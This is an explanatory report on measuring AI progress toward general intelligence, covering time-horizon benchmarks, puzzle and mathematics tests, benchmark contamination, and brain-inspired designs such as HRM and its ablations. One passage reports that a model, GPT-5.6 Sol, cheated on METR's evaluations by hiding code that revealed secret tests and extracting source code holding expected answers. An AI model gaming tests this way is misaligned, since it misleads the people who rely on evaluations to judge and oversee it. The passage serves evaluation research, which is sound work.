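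The curve's steepness, *b*, determines how far apart the two horizons are. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, and 10.7ᵇ = 4 when *b* is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. If *b* were 1, each doubling would halve the odds, and the 80% horizon would be 72 minutes for the same 50% horizon. Extending the actual curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

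On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A low 80% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model fails at random on one easy task in five. Much of the flatness of the curve comes from differences between tasks that take people equally long. This partly supports Marcus, who called human time a flawed measure of difficulty for machines. But a time horizon only requires longer tasks to be harder on average, which is true of METR's tasks.

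However, tasks don't get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a curve that could bend. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through most of this easy stretch between early 2023 and late 2024, so a doubling since then represents a larger gain in ability than most earlier doublings. This makes it harder to dismiss the recent speed-up as an artifact of measuring ability by task length.

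Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If they were all slower than typical experts by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error varied with task length, which could happen because few people have attempted the longest tasks.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

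*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the figures below for GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and implies the figure for GPT-5.2. OpenAI makes the GPT models and o1, and its competitor Anthropic makes the Claude models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
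| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, a doubling every 4.7 months on average. METR's own estimates depend on the starting date. In 2025, METR found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and suspected a faster rate since 2024. In January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and got a doubling time of 196 days for the full series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024 (METR 2026). In May, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months. The shorter periods contain fewer models, so a single unusual result can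 change their estimates a lot.

In March 2026, METR corrected its recent time horizon values because it had made a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Too strong a penalty makes the curve too flat. If a model solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, which exaggerates the horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. When horizons double every four months, that is less than six weeks' progress, so the correction changed the overall picture little.

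Random error is a much bigger problem. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Horizons have doubled every 5.6 months since GPT-4 if the last point is 5 hours, and every 3.5 months if it is 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Timothy Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

The noise arises because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as ones it completes. In its February progress report, METR (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a model solves more than half of even the longest tasks, its success curve falls to 50% beyond the range of the data, and a few successes or failures can move that point by many hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

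The next model caused a different difficulty. In June, METR (2026) started to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR counts as cheating any attempt to score better by exploiting a bug or using a forbidden method. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared.)

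METR found that Sol's result depended heavily on how cheating was scored, and did not consider any of its figures robust. Suppose a model passes 60% of ten-hour tasks, but half of those passes come from cheating. If METR counts them as successes, the 50% horizon is above ten hours. If it counts them as failures, the success rate falls to 30% and the horizon is well below ten hours. If it excludes those attempts, the success rate is 43%. Reviewers can correct for the cheating they find, but a model skilled enough to exploit a test may also do so in ways they miss.

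On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. According to this summary, the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, which is hard to avoid when a task might take weeks, so the long end of the scale now depends more on judgement than the short end does.

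### New puzzles and hard mathematics

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designs tests that ordinary people can pass and for which memorised knowledge is little help. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is.

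Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, commissioned mathematicians to write the problems for a test called FrontierMath. The hardest set, Tier 4, can take specialists weeks. A program checks the final answer to each problem.

| Test | Best score at launch | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | 11 months |
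| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | no score | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 14 months |

A harness is the program that shows a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. In a long game, the record of earlier moves becomes too long to keep in full, so only part of it can be retained. The Standard harness handles this the same way for every model. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use features that OpenAI designed for choosing what to keep, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes this harness as inaccessible to OpenAI's competitors.

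The Standard score is fairer for comparing models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, so Astra roughly doubled the best result within six weeks. The Provider Adapter score is arguably a better measure of what the whole system can do, because people playing the games also use all the memory they have. Since the model was the same in both cases, the difference of 37 percentage points came from the software around it. In a short game, good record-keeping can evidently make up for a model's inability to learn lastingly, but these scores don't show whether it can do so in a job that lasts for months.

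The scores also depend on how many moves a player makes. Under the rule ARC Prize published at launch, a system that completes a level in twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Scores near zero at launch could therefore come from using too many moves as well as from failing levels, and part of the later rise could come from using fewer. While earning its headline score, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average, according to Live Science. This weakens the argument that large models lack the data efficiency AGI would need, at least for learning that fits within a single session. However, Astra had far more training than any human player before it saw the first game.

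OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch of Astra that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. The ARC Prize organisers disagreed that their test could establish this. Their puzzles are closed worlds in which the same move always has the same effect, whereas the effects of actions in ordinary life are much less predictable. Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that models lacked an ability most people have, and a high score removes only that objection to calling them general.

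FrontierMath gives no comparable evidence about ordinary abilities, since hardly anyone can solve its problems. It does count against the view that models can handle only questions of a kind that is common in their training text. Even so, the mathematicians chose the questions and made sure that each had an answer a computer could check, which leaves out the parts of research where someone decides what is worth proving and explains why it is true. (Problems that nobody has solved are a stricter test, and models have begun to solve some.)

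### One number for many tests

When models reach nearly full marks, a test can no longer separate them. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that a model with ability *C* will score

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a test of difficulty *D*, where *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the scores it has. No model has to take every test. If one group of models took an easy test and a middling one, and a later group took the middling test and a hard one, the middling test links the two groups.

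The units are arbitrary, since Epoch sets the scale by giving two models fixed scores. On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months, which is also what the time horizons themselves suggest.

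The two measures agree, but they are hardly independent. The rule of thumb comes from models that METR had measured, and both measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but noted that they were concentrated in these two fields, where companies have focused their training because software can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test in which models have no access to outside tools, although it had too little early data to be sure. Anthropic's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

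An average can also hide weaknesses. Astra scores 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics, a record in September, but only 164 on the version for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Differences this small hardly matter, but gaps in ability are crucial when judging whether a system is AGI. A system could lead the index for years while failing at something every adult can do, if none of the tests included it.

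### Faulty questions and leaked answers

In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43, so Astra's 97.6% and the 5% at launch come from somewhat different tests. A wrong answer key normally causes a correct solution to be marked wrong, so the errors would have lowered scores on the original version. But they can't explain much of the difference, because a model that scored 5% was also failing most of the sound problems.

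Leaked answers have the opposite effect. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and companies long used it to advertise their models' programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that has memorised the accepted solution can pass such a test when a good programmer would fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore come from better programming or from better recall.

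Test designers try to prevent leaks by keeping questions secret. METR has published only a few of its tasks, and ARC Prize uses hidden games for its official scores. FrontierMath is less secure, because OpenAI paid for it and received many of the problems and answers, although Epoch held some back to check for memorisation. Leaks are a poor explanation for the general rise in scores, because scores rose on both old and new tests. ARC-AGI-3 was only months old when Astra took it, and its games did not exist when developers assembled most of the text that models learn from. Companies can still train their models on the published games and on similar ones they make themselves, so a high score may partly reflect training for that type of game.

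### Tasks that a program can score

Witkin mainly objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, in ways METR itself had already listed. Software scores every task, which rules out tasks whose success is a matter of opinion. None involves cooperating or competing with anyone else. Few require careful use of a limited resource or have severe consequences for a mistake. Reinforcement learning works best under the same conditions, so developers train models most effectively on the kind of work that is easiest to test. Scores can therefore rise quickly while abilities that are harder to measure improve more slowly.

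METR has looked for this difference directly. In 2025, it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from real open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for the projects to use, because it lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was poorly written. A newer model would do better, but the November 2026 update suggests that the difference persists in some form. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, among other tasks, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the inclusion of such tasks and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them.

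It is harder to say whether abilities that can't be scored automatically are improving at a similar rate from a lower starting point. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends at different levels in other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, but the data were less reliable than for software. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 16-hour horizon in programming might then have a horizon of a few minutes in some other office job, and most definitions of AGI would require it to catch up there as well.

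### From tests to jobs

METR denies that a model with an eight-hour horizon could do a day's work in most jobs. The people it times start each task with no background, like new employees, whereas someone who knows a project can often do the same work much faster. Real work also involves other people and is seldom fully specified.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

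METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the rate on METR's tests. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve has become flatter. The agents have improved quickly on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Both results are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% result is less reliable because its horizons lie well outside the range of the data.

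Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed data. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. He estimates that tests imply 80% horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

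Naam's ratios exaggerate the failure of the tests, because METR measures how long tasks take a capable newcomer, while the companies estimate how long they take their own researchers. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than a newcomer. If so, a remaining factor of three or four would reflect how much messier real work is. He also inferred the test horizons of the newest models from their index scores, since METR had not measured them directly. His point about the slow growth of the 80% horizon is more troubling for anyone who expects AGI soon, because timing experts instead of newcomers would change the length of every task but not the rate of growth. Employers need at least 80% reliability to leave work unattended, and usually much more.

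In November, Kelly Hong (2026) reported a more direct comparison in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Six models attempted some of the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff, and Epoch judged the results by the standard it expects of an employee. None of them met it, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's own index. Epoch is a small employer that mostly does research and writing, so other workplaces might have got better results. But the Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers this kind of work, and its 90th-percentile standard is higher than Epoch's.

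## Experiments comparing large models with brains and brain-inspired designs

A model that falls short of an employer's standard may need only more of the training that has worked so far, or it may lack something that brains have. Researchers look for such gaps by comparing models with human learners. They can then build an idea from neuroscience into a model and test whether the new version beats the original. The idea's effect is hard to isolate, because a new design usually changes several things at once.

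### Words heard and words read

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, were trained on about 36 trillion tokens. That is very roughly 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 times as many as the child has heard.

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition, measures what language models can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. In *Call for Papers*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) announced two tracks that used fixed collections of 10 million and 100 million words, modelled on what children hear. A third track limited only the amount of text, so teams could choose their own text and add other kinds of data. The organisers scored every entry with the same tests of grammar and understanding. In a typical grammar test, a model must give a correct sentence a higher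 probability than a nearly identical incorrect one.

The first round of the BabyLM Challenge drew more than 30 entries. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt and colleagues, 2025), the winners used a transformer adapted to small amounts of text, and they outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many other teams tried curriculum learning, which means training on easy material before hard material, as children often do. It mostly failed, though it produced a few modest gains.

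*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the best of the 31 entries in the next round combined two training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. No entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline. Average scores rose strongly with the computation a team used, even though all teams had the same limit on text. Teams could train on their text as many times as they liked, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

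These results make the ratio of 270,000 look less damning. A transformer can learn a good deal of grammar from a hundred million words, so large models must use most of their trillions of words to learn other things, mainly knowledge of the world. The winning changes also came from machine learning, while the most popular idea from child development helped little. But the tests are narrow, and none of these small models can hold a conversation the way a 13-year-old can.

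The comparison may be unfair to models, because children start with what evolution has given them, but the size of the human genome limits how much that can be. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The genome is far too small to list the strengths of a brain's connections, so children must inherit something more compact, such as a wiring plan, a set of drives and a good way of learning. Evolution may have needed a very long time to find it, but it could still be short enough for people to write down.

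Children also see, hear and touch things while they learn to talk. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. In a test covering 22 common words, the network chose the right picture out of four 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A general-purpose network can thus learn some words from one child's data, but two-year-olds typically say a few hundred.

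Models also learn much more than any child does. They learn dozens of languages, several programming languages and the contents of many textbooks from their trillions of words. A fairer comparison would divide the number of words by how much the learner gained from them, but nobody knows how to measure that. Developers also need to train a model only once, since every copy starts with everything the original learned, while each child has to start from the beginning.

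How much text a model needs therefore matters less for a forecast about AGI than Kokotajlo's worry about jobs that offer few examples to learn from. People get better at such jobs by doing them.

### Learning on the job

In an April 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Hassabis listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide. Assistants lose track of information in long conversations even when they have room for it, and models that solve difficult mathematical problems still make basic mistakes in logic. Improving current training methods might fix the mistakes in logic, but it is less clear that this could provide continual learning, because ordinary training causes catastrophic forgetting. Shankar and colleagues also list lifelong learning without such forgetting as one of the four critical challenges for brain-inspired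 AGI.

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation of how brains learn new things without losing old memories. In their theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and later replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and mixes them with older memories. Engineers can imitate this by training a network on a mixture of old and new examples. The method works, but they can justify it without reference to the hippocampus, because parameters that fit the mixture must also fit the old examples.

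Researchers at Google DeepMind borrowed more directly in 2017. Experiments on mice suggested that the brain protects the connections on which existing skills depend. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, protects a network's parameters by minimising

*E*(*θ*) + (*λ*/2) Σ *Fᵢ* (*θᵢ* − *aᵢ*)²

where *E* is the error on the new task, *aᵢ* is the value that parameter *i* had after the old task, and *Fᵢ* estimates how much the old task depends on it. The constant *λ* sets how strongly the network resists change. An important parameter has a high *F*, so moving it is costly, and the network learns the new task mainly with the others. As tasks accumulate, fewer parameters remain free.

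Google's Titans design (2025) includes a memory module whose parameters keep changing while the model reads. Surprising input changes them most, on the grounds that people remember surprising events best, and old contents gradually fade. The surprise is the gradient of the module's error, and the fading is weight decay, which engineers have used for decades to keep parameters small. The module is in effect trained by an ordinary method while the model is in use, so someone could derive the whole design without thinking about human memory.

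Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the few slots that the model used much more for new facts than for ordinary text. They offered no theory of human memory for this approach. After the model learned the new facts, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained the whole network instead.

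None of these experiments isolates a contribution from neuroscience, because each method presented as brain-inspired also follows from a standard engineering argument. The experiments also test whether a model can learn a batch of facts without forgetting others, which is much easier than the ability at issue, getting steadily better at a job for a year.

Some people reply that models don't need lasting changes to their parameters if they can read enough text at once. Several models can read a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words. If a job's messages, documents and working notes came to 20,000 words a day, a million tokens would cover 37 working days. After that, an agent would have to summarise its records and look things up, as people do with files. Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with better record-keeping, which supports this reply, at least for short games.

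Longer contexts take much more computation because standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Written notes may also fail to capture what needs to be learned. In a 2025 essay, Patel imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending him away at the first mistake and giving written advice to the next student, who has never played either. Nobody would learn to play this way, he argued, however good the notes became. Much office work is less like playing the saxophone because its rules and precedents are already in writing, though judging which client is about to leave may be more like it.

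Developers can also collect the experience of thousands of agents and train the next version of the model on it every few months. Each agent would learn more slowly than a new employee, but it would gain from the others' mistakes as well as its own. Testing whether notes and periodic retraining are enough would require comparing an agent's work after six months in a job with its work in the first week, and current tests are far too short for that.

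### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, a small network from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence seemed to show that copying the brain's organisation could substitute for size. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases the network, HRM, on three principles from neuroscience. The brain processes information in a hierarchy of areas, the higher areas work more slowly than the lower ones, and feedback connections let the brain refine a result repeatedly. HRM therefore has a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed computation.

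Each module keeps a list of numbers as its state. The fast module updates its state *L* several times, using the puzzle *x* and the slow module's state *H*:

*L* ← *f*(*L*, *H*, *x*)

The slow module then updates its own state once, using what the fast one has arrived at:

*H* ← *g*(*H*, *L*)

After a few such cycles, the program reads an answer from *H*. It can then feed both states back in for another round, up to 16 times, and a learned signal determines when to stop. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the parameters after every round.

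HRM resembles current AI more than the publicity implied. Both modules are small transformers with the same refinements as large language models, and they learn by a shortened form of backpropagation. According to a footnote in the paper, the modules are conceptual and do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

The paper reports that HRM solved 40.3% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of the coloured-grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. HRM had only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize reports testing HRM on 100 hidden tasks, where it scored 32%. ARC Prize considered the drop on the high side of normal and found no sign that the model had merely fitted the public tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not count as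 meaningful progress.

The other figures need more qualification. HRM's thousand or so ARC training examples included the worked examples from the tasks it would be tested on, though not the test answers, and the program created up to 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating grids and swapping colours. When HRM solves a task, it receives an identification number instead of the worked examples, and it has to learn during training what each number means. It can therefore attempt only tasks that were included in its training, whereas a large model can read a new task and try it at once.

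The table that stores those identification numbers adds about 449 million parameters to the network's 27 million, according to *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). It holds 512 parameters for each of some 876,000 altered tasks. The well-known figure of 27 million therefore leaves out 94% of HRM's parameters, though even the full model is far smaller than a large language model.

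The claim that HRM solves Sudoku almost perfectly has a similar problem. The paper's abstract mentions it alongside 1,000 training examples, but HRM came close to perfection only after training on 3.8 million puzzles. With 1,000 puzzles, it solved 55% of a very hard test set. This was still a remarkable result, because a plain transformer of the same size solved none of the puzzles.

### Taking the design apart

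ARC Prize ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system at a time, to find which part of HRM was responsible for its ARC scores. When it replaced the two modules with an untuned ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the score was within about five points of HRM's. HRM also used more computation, which may explain some of the difference. Changing the number of fast and slow steps from the original settings only reduced performance.

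The repeated rounds mattered far more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using them in training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both had only one round to answer.

HRM's rounds also had a biological rationale. Feedback was one of the three principles, and the paper links correcting the model after every round to the brain's rhythms, which are thought to govern when learning happens. But engineers had already built a similar loop without drawing on those rhythms. ARC Prize notes that the Universal Transformer, a machine learning design from 2018, combined a transformer in a loop with a learned signal for stopping.

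Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and rebuilt the model without any biological argument. She noticed that the slow module's state was the current draft of the answer in numerical form, while the fast module's state worked like rough notes. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) therefore has a single two-layer network that revises the notes six times, then revises the answer, and repeats. ARC Prize gave the paper first place in its 2025 paper awards.

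In September 2026, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues retrained HRM, TRM and a third design with the same data format and scoring (*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*). They used what they learned to build their own model, which limits how far each step can change the state so that errors don't build up over many repetitions.

| Test | HRM (27M) | TRM (5M or 7M) | Shakhvalieva and colleagues (13.6M) |
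|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard Sudoku | 55.0% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
| Shortest path through a maze | 74.5% | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | 40.3% | 44.6% | 59.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public tasks | 5.0% | 7.8% | 11.7% |

The sizes in brackets are millions of network parameters and leave out the table of task numbers.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations on Sudoku are some evidence against the biological account. HRM's training traced errors back through only the last step of each module, which its inventors defended partly on the grounds that a brain could do it. Tracing errors back through a full cycle raised TRM's score from 56.5% to 87.4%, the largest gain among her ablations. Giving TRM two separate networks, as in HRM, lowered the score to 82.4%.

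She did keep HRM's two states, however, and TRM still updates one of them more often than the other. Its Sudoku score fell to 71.9% with a single state and to 77.6% with seven. She says a model with only one state has to store its draft answer and its notes in the same place.

Later studies have narrowed down what the hierarchy contributes. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared separate fast and slow modules with a single shared module at equal parameter counts. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and Conway's Game of Life, and there was almost no difference on arithmetic. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a looped transformer with no hierarchy slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku. By altering HRM's two states as it ran, they also found that the developing solution was mainly in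 the slow state in Sudoku, while in mazes the fast state carried most of the path until the final step. So the division into planner and worker that inspired the design doesn't hold across tasks.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, have since managed with one state, and their result is kinder to the original idea than it first appears. They update each number *s* in the state by

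*s* ← (1 − *a*) *s* + *a* × (new output)

with a different rate *a* for different numbers. Where *a* is 1, the number simply copies the latest output. At the lowest rate, 1/49, more than half of an output's contribution is still there 30 steps later. The program reads the answer only from the slower half of the numbers. With the same data and computation, this model beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and 8.4 on a collection of pencil puzzles, and equalled it on mazes. A plain single state, by contrast, memorised over 99% of the training puzzles but solved only 52% to 57% of new ones.

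So two modules seem unnecessary, but working at several speeds does help. Glass and colleagues say this is because slow updates prevent memorisation. They also note that engineers had built networks with several speeds well before HRM.

HRM is only one case, tested with small models and mostly on puzzles. The ablations show that the most distinctive part of its design added little on these tasks, but they aren't evidence about ideas from the brain that nobody has yet tried in this way. Thinking about the brain may still have helped HRM's inventors, who may have found a good design for a partly wrong reason. TRM began as a simplification of their work, but the later gains came from ablations and training experiments that required no further facts about the brain.

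### From puzzles to language

Sapient's next model is the best evidence for brain-inspired designs. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter language model with the same fast and slow modules on 40 billion distinct tokens, at a cost of about $1,500. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, and was competitive with open models of two to seven billion parameters trained on 100 to 900 times as many tokens.

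The paper's ablation shows that most of this advantage came from other changes. The researchers started with an ordinary transformer and added one change at a time, keeping total training computation equal. DROP tests reading comprehension, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Model and training | MMLU | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that learns to predict questions and answers | 40.6% | 38.2% | 48.4% |
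| The same, learning to predict only the answers | 47.7% | 54.2% | 69.8% |
| The same, with attention in both directions across the question | 53.2% | 75.3% | 75.1% |
| HRM in place of the transformer | 60.7% | 82.2% | 84.5% |

The brain-inspired architecture added between 7 and 9.5 points on these tests. The two changes before it, which were not inspired by the brain, together added between 12.6 and 37. The order of the changes affects how much of the gain is attributed to each, but HRM gained only about three points on MMLU when the researchers compared the two architectures before making the other changes.

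Even so, seven points at equal computation is a respectable gain, and some of it may be due to the hierarchy. On DROP, the best looped design without one scored 79.9%, 2.3 points below HRM. A language version of TRM, with a single shared network, was unstable at a billion parameters. At 600 million parameters it trained well and used about as much computation as the billion-parameter HRM, but it scored 78.5% on GSM8K against HRM's 84.5%. (The comparison also varies the number of parameters, so it can't show how much the separate modules contributed.)

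The company ran these tests on its own design. The model also learned entirely from questions with answers, a format close to that of the tests, so its savings over models that read general text may not carry over to other uses. The 40 billion tokens are about 30 billion words, still 300 times what a 13-year-old has heard. If other laboratories confirmed the gain in a model a hundred times the size, the case that brain-inspired structure adds something would be much stronger. Those laboratories could also adopt the structure, as engineers did with convolution.

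### Likenesses found afterwards

Other researchers have looked for signs that large models already resemble brains. They usually record the brain activity of people reading or listening to a text, and give the same text to a model. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the recordings from the numbers the model computes for that text, and test the formula on text not used in the fitting. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 language models. On one set of brain scans, the best model predicted nearly all the variation that was not noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better.

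*The brain-AI convergence* (Ohmae and Ohmae, 2025) uses such findings to argue that brains and language models independently arrived at the same principle. Both learn by predicting what comes next and correcting their errors, and both use what they have learned to understand input and produce output. According to the review, cortical recordings contain signals for the predicted next word and for the error in that prediction. But the cortex also predicts further ahead and more abstractly, and it takes in words one at a time, while a transformer can process a whole passage at once.

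A good match in such studies can have trivial causes. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading. If researchers split the scans at random between the fitting set and the test set, a formula can do well by exploiting that similarity. With this common split, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did.

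Even a real resemblance to the brain may not improve a model's performance. Wang and colleagues (2025) compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many independent directions a network's activity varies in. If *λᵢ* is the amount of variation in direction *i*, the measure is (Σ*λᵢ*)² / Σ*λᵢ*², which equals *k* when activity varies equally in *k* directions. After training, it was 90 for HRM's slow module and 30 for the fast one, a ratio of 3. In mice, the ratio between higher and lower areas is about 2.25. The two modules had almost equal values before training, so the difference arose through learning. They rightly call this evidence correlational, since Rodrigues and Kang's looped transformer did slightly better on Sudoku without such a pair of modules.

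In July 2026, Gurnee and co-authors published a paper on a global workspace in language models. The idea comes from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. He held that the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small workspace that makes it available to all of them. Transformers share information in a similar way by design, since each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers that every later layer reads. Engineers introduced this arrangement because very deep networks were hard to train without it. If only a little of the information in a model is used as widely as Baars described, training must have produced that restriction, since nobody built it in.

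If people first discovered a feature by examining finished models, nobody can have used it as a blueprint. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens and a retina, though their common ancestor had neither, because the same problem favoured the same solution. When models and brains share a feature in this way, there is less need to consult neuroscience about it, because ordinary training produced it anyway. This reasoning does not extend to abilities that training has not produced, such as lasting learning from a single day's work.

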